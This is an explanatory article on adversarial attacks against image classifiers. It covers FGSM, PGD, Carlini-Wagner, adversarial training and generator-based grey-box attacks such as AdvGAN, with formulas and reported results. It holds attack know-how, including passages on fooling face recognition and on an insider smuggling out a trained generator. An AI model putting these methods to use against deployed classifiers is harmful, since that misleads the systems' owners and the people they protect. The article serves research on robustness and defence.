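# Grey-box adversarial examples from generative adversarial networks: paying for the attack in advance

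## Adversarial examples, generative networks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual way to make one is to compute how the model's error would change with each pixel of an image and adjust the pixels accordingly, repeating the process for every new image. Another way is to train a second neural network, an attack generator, which takes in an image and produces the altered version in a single forward pass. Most of the computation then happens while the generator trains, and the attacker no longer needs the target model afterwards. Researchers call such attacks grey-box, or semi-whitebox.

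The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Suppose a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count another image z as adversarial if the classifier puts z in a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid image, with every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The number ε is the perturbation bound. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class t, which is harder. An attacker who can do that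 for every t can also carry out an untargeted attack by running all the targeted attacks and keeping the result closest to x.

Two definitions of distance are common. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An L-infinity bound of 0.3 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 bound of 2 allows only the second. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which distance and bound were used.

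Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 784 pixels in the same image by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift without changing the L-infinity distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this effect to explain most of their vulnerability to adversarial examples.

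Three image collections are common in this literature. MNIST consists of handwritten digits at the 784-pixel size just used. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. ImageNet has large photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical classifier for it takes about 268,000 numbers per image as input. The usual L-infinity bounds are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The MNIST bound can be much larger because MNIST pixels are nearly all pure black or pure white, so a shift of 0.3 leaves the digit legible. A bound above 0.5 would be meaningless, because the attacker could turn every image a uniform grey.

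### Three attacks that start afresh on each input

Training a classifier means computing a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model with weights θ does badly on image x with true label y, and then adjusting θ to reduce it. Backpropagation supplies the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. The same procedure can supply the gradient with respect to the pixels, and that is all the first attack needs. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is one line:

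```
x' = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )
```

Each pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no perturbation within the L-infinity bound could raise it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wanted class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. Either version requires one gradient computation per image. The method is crude but still very harmful to an undefended model. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

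Real losses curve, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

```
x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ) )
```

α is the step size, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Under an L-infinity bound, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point inside the region and used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so K steps require K gradient computations per image.

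PGD could get stuck on a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This extrapolates from experiments, which don't rule out a perturbation with much higher loss that gradient steps seldom reach.

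The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the bound and push the loss up. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation δ that does the job at all. In its L2 form the attack solves

```
minimise  ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)
where     f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ ,  −κ )
```

Z(x')ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before conversion to a probability. The inner difference is the margin by which the best rival class still beats the target class t. Once t is ahead by κ, the term stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the objective further only by shrinking δ. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two goals. Its right value isn't known beforehand, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. They ran 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each,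 or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target class. This was usually more than they needed, since 1,000 steps got within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time, but even a tenth as many computations would be hundreds of times what PGD uses. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, including against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

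### Access and scoring

All three attacks need gradients, so they require white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can instead compute the attack on a surrogate model they control and rely on transfer, which means that adversarial examples for one model often fool another.

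The difference access makes shows up clearly in results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a CIFAR-10 classifier they had hardened against attack. It labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, with a bound of 8/255, the percentages still correct were:

| Model on which the attacker computes gradients | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
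| The classifier itself (white-box) | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| A separately trained, equally hardened copy | 67.0 | 64.2 | – | 78.7 |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | 85.6 | 86.0 | – | – |

The last column also uses PGD inside the fixed bound, but maximises Carlini and Wagner's margin instead of the usual loss. Seven-step PGD removes 37 percentage points of accuracy when the gradients come from the classifier itself and about one when they come from the copy, with nothing else changed. The Carlini-Wagner loss is clearly more effective than FGSM when the attack is computed on the classifier but less effective when it is computed on the copy, so an attack's strength against one model is a poor guide to its strength against another.

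The figures in the table are robust accuracies, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. Papers about attacks more often report the attack success rate, which is easy to convert to and from robust accuracy if the denominator is known. For example, the classifier gets 87.3% of test images right before the attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The attack therefore flips 41.5 of the 87.3 percentage points, a success rate of 47.5%. A paper that also counts the images the model already had wrong would report 54.2% for the same experiment. This conversion doesn't work for targeted attacks, because if the attacker wants a panda classified as a gibbon and the model classifies it as a lemur, the model has made an error but the attack has still failed.

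Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it, as the increase from 7 to 20 iterations does in the table. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. They found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

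### Adversarial training and why it is expensive

The most durable defence so far is to train the classifier on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

```
min over θ of   average over (x, y) of   [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, a training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, computes the loss on the results and updates the weights to reduce it. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial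 loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner maximization. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and K-step PGD adds K more pairs before each update. The attack therefore accounts for 7 of every 8 pairs with 7 steps, and 40 of every 41 with 40 steps. Consistent with this, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generating the adversarial examples took 85% to 99% of the time per batch across three object detectors. The defender cannot simply store the perturbations and reuse them, because each update changes the weights, and perturbations computed for an earlier version of the model may have little effect on the current one.

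This adds up over a whole training run. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, called the standard method impractical on ImageNet and proposed a faster one that computes the attack gradient and the weight gradient in the same backward pass. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), even that version took over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, whereas ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively. Hardware has improved since, but Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, still put multi-step adversarial training at roughly K times the computation of ordinary training. They think the problem persists more because of this computation than because there is no effective defence.

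An obvious way to reduce computation is to set K to 1 and train on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, and their network's error rate on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the improvement may hold only for FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger bounds, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. This failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, can happen within a single pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) attributes the failure to fixed step sizes. If every training attack lands at the same distance from the original image, the classifier can reduce its loss only at that distance and remain vulnerable to an attack that stops halfway. Randomising or adapting the step size helps,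 but any faster replacement for the inner search runs a similar risk if its attacks are too predictable.

### Generative adversarial networks

The machinery for a different kind of replacement came from research on image synthesis. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. "Adversarial" here refers to that contest, and has nothing to do with fooling a classifier that somebody already uses. In the original design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the generator G turns a vector of random noise z into an artificial image. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Their training objective is

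```
min over G, max over D of   average of log D(x)  +  average of log( 1 − D(G(z)) )
```

with the first average over real images x and the second over noise. Suppose D outputs 0.9 on every real image and 0.1 on every artificial one. The objective is then 2 × log 0.9, about −0.21, close to its ceiling of zero. If the artificial images become indistinguishable from real ones, D can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere, and the value drops to −log 4, about −1.39. Updates to D push the value up and updates to G push it down, in alternation.

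Early in training the artificial images are poor, so D(G(z)) is close to zero. There log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat, and G receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point but a much steeper slope early in training. Even with this change, if G trains too long without an update to D, it can collapse to producing the same few images whatever the input noise.

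The GAN design is attractive for attacks because a trained GAN produces a complete image in one forward pass, with no search and no gradients. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) contrasted this with WaveNet, a speech model that generates its output one value at a time and needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio. PGD is also sequential, since each step depends on the gradient from the step before. AdvGAN, an attack built on the GAN design, feeds the generator a real image instead of noise and trains it to mislead both a target model and the discriminator.

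Can a network trained once replace the repeated inner search? In the min-max problem, a single set of generator weights would replace the separate maximisation over δ for each image. An attacker at least has a fixed target, but in adversarial training the classifier changes with every update, so it is not obvious that training the generator once could ever be enough.

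## What grey-box access means

In the grey-box setting, the attacker trains a generator with full access to the target model and then uses it with none. The chain rule shows why training needs the target. Let w be the generator's weights and x' = x + G(x) the altered image. Each training step computes

```
∂L/∂w  =  ( ∂L/∂x' ) · ( ∂x'/∂w )
```

The factor ∂L/∂x' is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and ∂x'/∂w involves only the attacker's own generator. FGSM and PGD use the pixel gradient to alter a single image, while generator training uses it to adjust weights that are reused for every later image. After training, the attacker only has to compute x + G(x), which doesn't involve the target. The attacker still submits the altered image to the target, but needs no gradient, score or label back.

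### How the term arose

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN and named this setting "semi-whitebox". They wrote that with FGSM and optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, by contrast, the attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters "all the time". They called the attack black-box if the attacker could only query the target, even though the generator was the same.

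The word "gray" followed a year later, when *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* defined a "semi-white (gray) box attack" as one where the attacker trains a generative model in a white-box setting and then no longer needs the victim model. It gave two examples, AdvGAN and the generator of altered face photographs in *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019). Deb and Jain also co-authored the review.

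This meaning is still in use. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) applied it to text, and Kilany and Mahfouz's *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) repeats the review's definition almost word for word.

### Other meanings of the same words

Elsewhere, "grey-box" usually means that the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. *Wild Patterns* (2017), which predates AdvGAN, places "limited-knowledge" grey-box attacks between perfect-knowledge white-box attacks and zero-knowledge black-box ones. The American standards agency NIST defines the term similarly in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) also gives the first of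 these examples. By this definition, someone who trains AdvGAN with full access to the target is a white-box attacker.

Papers about defences often use "grey-box" to describe what the attacker knows about the defence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), the grey-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters but not that a defence will process the image first. In *MagNet* (2017), the attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters. Li, Zeng and colleagues found three different definitions in earlier work and had to choose one for *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

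"Semi-white box" has a second meaning. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) and Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal's *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks* (2019) use it for FGSM attacks in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but none of the defence. Xiao and colleagues class FGSM only as a white-box attack. The difference could mislead someone comparing results. Sahay and colleagues report that their defended MNIST classifier kept 97.14% of its original accuracy under "semi-white box" attack, averaged over perturbation bounds from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas an undefended one kept 15.95%. Those figures are for FGSM and don't measure how well the defence would resist a trained generator.

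Surveys disagree about whether attacks computed on a surrogate are grey-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls them black-box if the attacker never queries the victim, and uses "grey-box" only for attacks that query it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" as another name for transfer attacks.

Attacks that use train-once generators are also called white-box or black-box. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Tricker to get AI-made images past detectors. They call the attack white-box when they test it on the detector it trained against. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) describe their generator for time series as a black-box attack, although they acknowledge that every training step of the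 basic version backpropagates through the target. Identifying the setting therefore requires checking which model supplied the gradients, and when.

### Four borderline cases

If the target model is retrained every week, the generator is a grey-box attack only on the version it trained against. After the next retraining it becomes a transfer attack from an old version to a new one, unless the attacker regains access and updates it. How much strength it loses probably depends on how much the model changes. As a rough guide, seven-step PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier by 37 percentage points when computed on the classifier itself, and by 23 when computed on a separately trained copy. A model retrained from scratch should resemble that copy, and a light weekly update would presumably change less. These figures are for PGD, though, and a generator may lose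 strength at a different rate. Defences can change even faster than classifiers because, as Sahay and colleagues point out, a software update can replace a defence instantly.

**A target that randomises its inputs.** Some defences resize and pad each image at random before classifying it. The attacker can't know which random choice r the target will make, but can train the generator on many of them:

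```
maximise over G   average over x and r of   L( θ, T_r(x + G(x)), y )
```

T_r is the random transformation. Per-input attacks already use the same idea, called expectation over transformation, and it has helped to break many defences of this kind. It suits a generator because generator training already averages over images. The setting is still grey-box even if the target's response to a given image varies, as long as the attacker can sample from the same distribution of transformations during training.

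Some random defences are harder to sample from than others. *MagNet* describes a defender who picks one of eight autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild the image) at random. An attacker who holds all eight can train against their average. Li and colleagues train a new network from random weights for each incoming image, with 200 to 300 updates, so the weights that will process the attacked image don't exist while the generator is training. An attacker who knew the procedure could simulate it, but would have to repeat those updates for every training image, which might take too much computation to be practical.

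**An attacker who only ever had a surrogate** is carrying out a black-box attack by the definition used here, because the target itself never supplied a gradient. Deb and colleagues draw this distinction less clearly. They define semi-whitebox by access to "a white-box model" during training, which need not be the deployed one, and they present transfer to other face recognition systems as part of the same setting. The distinction matters in practice, because when they trained on one system and tested on five, the share of photographs that no longer matched their owner ranged from 99.67% on one system to 60.71% on a commercial one. Awad and colleagues distinguish the cases by calling the surrogate version "transfer-based black-box".

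**A universal perturbation.** Here the attacker computes a single pattern δ and adds it to every image. The requirement is that

```
‖δ‖ ≤ ε    and    P( C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − σ
```

where C(x) is the class the model assigns to x, P is the probability over images and σ is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes one pattern that changed the predictions of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on 85.4% of ImageNet test images. This count includes images that the classifier had wrong to begin with, so it isn't quite a loss of accuracy.

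An attacker who computes the pattern from the target's gradients needs the target beforehand and not afterwards, exactly as with AdvGAN. The review's definition would exclude it, because there is no generative model. But if grey-box describes a kind of access, it shouldn't matter whether the attacker stores a network or a pattern. A universal perturbation is just a generator that ignores its input, with G(x) = δ for every x. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, treat an attack as a function chosen from some class to maximise the average loss. If the class contains only constant functions, the result is a universal perturbation. At the same bound, with enough freedom in the generator to output any constant pattern, this gives an ordering of the best possible attacks:

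```
max over δ of  avg L(x + δ)   ≤   max over G of  avg L(x + G(x))   ≤   avg of  max over δ of L(x + δ)
```

The left inequality holds because letting G depend on x can only help the attack. The right one holds because no generator can do better on any image than the best perturbation for that image. The universal pattern is therefore in principle the weakest of the three attacks, but it takes the least computation to use, at one addition per pixel.

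### Does a generator really need less access?

One of the main advantages claimed for grey-box attacks is that they don't need the target model once the generator is trained. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* lists this alongside speed and easier use in defences. However, anyone who has the weights for long enough to train a generator can also copy them, and then run FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner on the copy without touching the deployed system. The copy's gradients stay correct until the owner changes the model, at which point the generator goes out of date too. The contrast that Xiao and colleagues drew with earlier attacks therefore holds only for an attacker who can't keep the model.

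A copy of the target's weights is also more flexible than a trained generator. Xiao and colleagues train AdvGAN for a particular target class and perturbation bound. To change either, the attacker would normally have to retrain the generator, which requires the target's gradients. Someone with the weights can choose a new class for every image or use a stronger attack developed later.

A generator may even need more access than PGD, measured in gradients. Awad and colleagues train each Tricker on 4,000 images for up to 60 passes, which takes up to 240,000 pixel gradients from the detector. Attacking 100 images with 40-step PGD takes 4,000. The generator removes the need for access later, but it does not reduce the access an attacker needs at the start.

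This is useful if the attacker can obtain gradients but not weights. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) notes that an owner can keep weights confidential by running the model in a trusted execution environment (a sealed part of a processor) or behind a cloud interface. An interface that returns only labels or scores would also rule out ordinary generator training. But if a rented service returned pixel gradients, perhaps to explain its decisions, the attacker would need nothing else from the target, by the chain rule above. They could send altered images, receive ∂L/∂x' and update the generator on their own machine. When the rental ended, they could no longer run PGD on the target, but the generator would still work. They could instead train a surrogate during the rental, but attacks developed on it would have to transfer to the target.

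Access might end before the attacker has finished training. To get around this, Baronov and colleagues run an iterated form of FGSM on the training set once, store the perturbations, and train a generator to reproduce them without using the target again. At ten steps per example, the 613 training examples in their largest dataset would require 6,130 gradients. The best generators trained this way nearly matched the iterated FGSM attack on that dataset. On a dataset with only 50 training examples, the weaker generators did much worse.

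The attacker could also be an insider who can run code with access to the weights but can take out only a small file. Tricker has about 8 million parameters, or 32 megabytes at four bytes each. A universal pattern for a typical ImageNet classifier would be roughly one megabyte. Either could be much easier to smuggle out than a very large model, but if the classifier is small, the insider might as well take its weights.

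Speed is a more common reason to want a generator, and it applies even to an attacker with a perfect copy. Deb and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per face for their generator and 11.74 seconds for PGD on the same hardware. Video at 30 frames per second leaves about 0.033 seconds per frame, so PGD could not keep up with a live feed at that speed. Sahay and colleagues also argue that the delay from an iterative attack makes a real-time system more likely to detect tampering and reject the input.

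FGSM comes closer to the generator's speed, at 0.03 seconds per face. It succeeded slightly more often than the generator on two of the face recognition systems, but it damaged the images far more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.25 and the generator's scored 0.95. The generator's time advantage should grow with the size of the target, because a per-input attack has to run the target forwards and backwards, while a trained generator doesn't run it at all.

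A defender doing adversarial training always has the weights of the classifier they are training, so an attack that works without those weights helps only if it also saves computation.

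## How the attack generator is trained

An attack generator can work without a discriminator. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained one using only a target classifier and a two-term loss. They compared this to artistic style transfer, where early methods restyled each photograph by gradient descent on its pixels and later ones trained a network to approximate the result in a single pass. AdvGAN added a discriminator a year later, but it isn't clear how much the discriminator helped.

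### Adversarial Transformation Networks

An Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN, is a network g that takes an image x and outputs an altered image g(x). For a target class t, training minimises

```
sum over x of   β · distance( g(x), x )  +  distance( f(g(x)), r(f(x), t) )
```

Both distances are L2, and f(x) is the target model's list of class probabilities. The image distance keeps g(x) close to the original, and β sets its weight. The output distance pulls the target model's probabilities for the altered image towards r(f(x), t), a reranked version of its probabilities for the original. To compute r, the attacker raises the probability of class t to α times the current maximum, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales the whole list to sum to 1.

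Suppose the attacker wants the target to classify an image of a 3 as a 7, and the target gives the original image probabilities of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7. With α = 1.5, the value Baluja and Fischer used, the value for 7 becomes 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20. Dividing by the new total of 2.15 gives 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The ATN is therefore trained to change the image so that the target ranks 7 first and otherwise keeps the original order. Baluja and Fischer could have required a probability of 1 for 7 and 0 for everything else, but they expected that preserving the order would require smaller changes to the image. The loss doesn't use the true label, so the attacker can train on unlabelled images.

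The target's weights stay frozen throughout, and only the ATN changes.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten ATNs, one per target digit, for each of three network designs and three values of β. The most successful design fooled the target classifier 69.1% of the time with β = 0.010, 84.1% with 0.005 and 95.9% with 0.001, but the altered digits looked less like the originals as β fell. When an attack succeeded, the classifier usually ranked the true class second, as intended. Some conversions were much harder than others. At β = 0.010, they found no 0 that the ATN could turn into a 1. In a separate test at β = 0.005, only 283 of 1,000 digits were successfully attacked by all ten ATNs. Nothing capped the size of the changes, so these success rates aren't directly comparable with rates measured under a perturbation bound.

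Baluja and Fischer then attacked Inception ResNet v2, a large ImageNet classifier, using five network designs and four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. They trained each of the 20 ATNs on 128,000 images, about a tenth of the training set. On 1,000 validation images, the designs that rebuilt the whole image succeeded between 56.6% and 92.1% of the time. The designs that output only a perturbation succeeded between 43.2% and 85.6% of the time on three of the classes but almost never on volcano, even though the training settings had been tuned on that class.

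The output of the perturbation-only networks also depended little on their input. One of them added nearly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to the lower left corner of every picture. Training had produced something close to a universal perturbation, even though the network could have perturbed each image differently.

In another experiment, Baluja and Fischer gave the ATN some of the target's internal activations for each image as extra input. Success rates hardly changed, although the target ranked the true class second more often. Using these activations would remove the main feature of a grey-box attack, because the target would have to process every new image before the ATN could.

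### AdvGAN's three losses

Baluja and Fischer suggested that a GAN discriminator might make the altered images more realistic. Xiao and colleagues, who describe their work as independent, used one in AdvGAN. The discriminator D learns to distinguish the altered image x' = x + G(x) from a real one, while the target model f, again with frozen weights, scores x'.

The training objective adds up three losses:

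```
L_adv    =  average of  max( max over i ≠ t of f(x')ᵢ − f(x')ₜ ,  0 )
L_GAN    =  average of  log D(x)   +   average of  log( 1 − D(x') )
L_hinge  =  average of  max( 0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c )

min over G, max over D of    L_adv  +  α · L_GAN  +  β · L_hinge
```

Here α and β are just weights, unrelated to the ATN's α and β.

**The fooling loss, L_adv,** can be any classification loss, such as cross-entropy. Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss in their experiments, with κ set to 0, so the loss stops falling once the score for the target class t equals the highest score among the other classes.

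**The GAN loss** has the same form as in an ordinary GAN. Xiao and colleagues took the discriminator's real examples from the original image's true class, so an altered 7 has to pass as a 7 rather than just any digit. In practice they replaced the logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable. The discriminator is trained to output 1 for real images and 0 for altered ones, and the generator is trained to bring D(x') closer to 1.

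**The hinge loss** is zero as long as the perturbation's L2 norm stays within a limit c, and grows in proportion to any excess. The limit is soft because the generator can exceed c if doing so lowers the total loss.

Xiao and colleagues adapted the generator from networks for image-to-image translation, which turn one picture into another of the same size. In the main text of their preprint, they describe the discriminator as similar to one of the MNIST targets, or to the 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, but in the appendix they list only three convolutional layers, with 8, 16 and 32 filters, and a single output. The difference could matter because a weak discriminator tests realism poorly.

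Later work has kept this basic recipe. *GE-AdvGAN* (2024), a variant that aims for better transfer between models, starts from the same weighted sum.

### One training iteration

As in other GANs, the attacker updates G and D in turn. With Xiao and colleagues' batch size of 128, an iteration goes roughly as follows:

1. G computes a perturbation for each of the 128 images, and the attacker adds it to the image.
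2. D scores the real and altered images. The attacker updates D to separate them better, leaving G alone.
3. The altered images pass through f and D, and the attacker computes the three losses.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the weighted sum back through f and D to G. The attacker updates only G.

The next iteration repeats this with a new batch. At the end the attacker keeps G and can discard the other two networks.

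Here is the generator's loss for a single image, with invented numbers. The attacker wants a handwritten 7 classified as a 2. The target gives the altered image a score of 6.0 for 7 and 4.5 for 2, and the other digits score lower. The discriminator outputs 0.3, and the perturbation has an L2 norm of 5. The attacker has chosen c = 4, α = 1 and β = 0.5. Using the squared-error version of the GAN loss,

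```
fooling loss     6.0 − 4.5           =  1.50
GAN loss         1 × (0.3 − 1)²      =  0.49
hinge loss       0.5 × (5 − 4)       =  0.50
total                                =  2.49
```

Suppose that some iterations later the scores are 5.2 for 7 and 5.6 for 2, the discriminator outputs 0.4 and the norm is 4.6. The fooling loss is now 0, the GAN loss is 0.36 and the hinge loss is 0.30, for a total of 0.66.

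From this point the fooling loss has no gradient for this image. The other two losses still push towards a smaller or more realistic perturbation, even if that reduces the 2's lead of 0.4. If the lead disappears, the fooling loss regains its gradient and counteracts them. Training with κ = 0 therefore probably leaves many altered images only just on the wrong side of the boundary. That is enough for training images, but leaves little margin for error on new ones. Requiring a larger lead would add margin, but would probably make the perturbations larger.

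### An L2 penalty and an L-infinity bound

The hinge loss limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, but Xiao and colleagues report their results under the usual L-infinity bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An L2 limit is a poor substitute for an L-infinity bound because it can allow a large change to a single pixel.

On MNIST, an L2 norm of 0.3 or less would guarantee that no pixel changed by more than 0.3, but AdvGAN's perturbations had much larger L2 norms. Xiao and colleagues list average changes of 0.144 to 0.157. These seem to be average absolute changes per pixel, because the same table lists about 0.03 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where FGSM moves every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031. Over MNIST's 784 pixels, an average change of 0.144 implies an L2 norm of at least 0.144 × √784, or about 4. The hinge loss can't have kept such perturbations inside the L-infinity bound on its own, so there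 must have been another step.

Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they enforce the bound. The obvious method, and the usual one in public implementations, is to clip every value of G(x) to between −0.3 and 0.3 and then clip the finished image to the valid pixel range. If the attacker does this during training, the target's gradients come from images that stay within the bound, and the generator can learn to spread its changes over more pixels. A generator whose output is clipped only after training may have come to rely on a few large changes, which clipping then reduces. When clipping is part of training, the hinge loss is a secondary control that discourages the generator from changing every pixel by the maximum amount.

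### Success rates on undefended models

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on five classifiers without defences, three for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. These are the results for the grey-box setting, with percentages for accuracy and success:

| | MNIST model A | MNIST model B | MNIST model C | CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 |
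| Attack success rate | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Average change per pixel | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

These are high rates for targeted attacks. The more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier was easier to fool, although two classifiers are too few for a general rule. The average change was about half the permitted 0.3 on MNIST and about four-fifths of the permitted 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The perturbations looked different from the ATN's soccer balls. Xiao and colleagues amplified the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet perturbations tenfold, and the results didn't resemble the original image or the target class.

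For larger pictures, Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 100 images from a 2017 competition set compatible with ImageNet. Each image had a random wrong class as its target, and no pixel could change by more than 0.01. All 100 attacks succeeded, though with a sample this small the true success rate could be as low as 97%. More importantly, they don't describe which images the generator trained on for this test, or how it handled so many target classes. If it trained on the same 100 images, the result would be weak evidence that the attack works on new ones.

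An independent test gave a much lower figure. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared AdvGAN with three tools that software engineers use to find inputs on which a model fails. They ran each tool on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and counted any wrong class as a success. They also measured LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the features a neural network extracts. A lower LPIPS means the altered image should look more like the original.

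| Dataset and target model | AdvGAN success rate | AdvGAN change (L2) | AdvGAN LPIPS | Lowest LPIPS among the other tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 3.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 83.8% | 5.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB3 | 32.0% | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The MNIST result agrees with the original paper. The CIFAR-10 result is 11 to 15 points lower, and on ImageNet AdvGAN failed on two-thirds of the images, even though any misclassification counted as a success.

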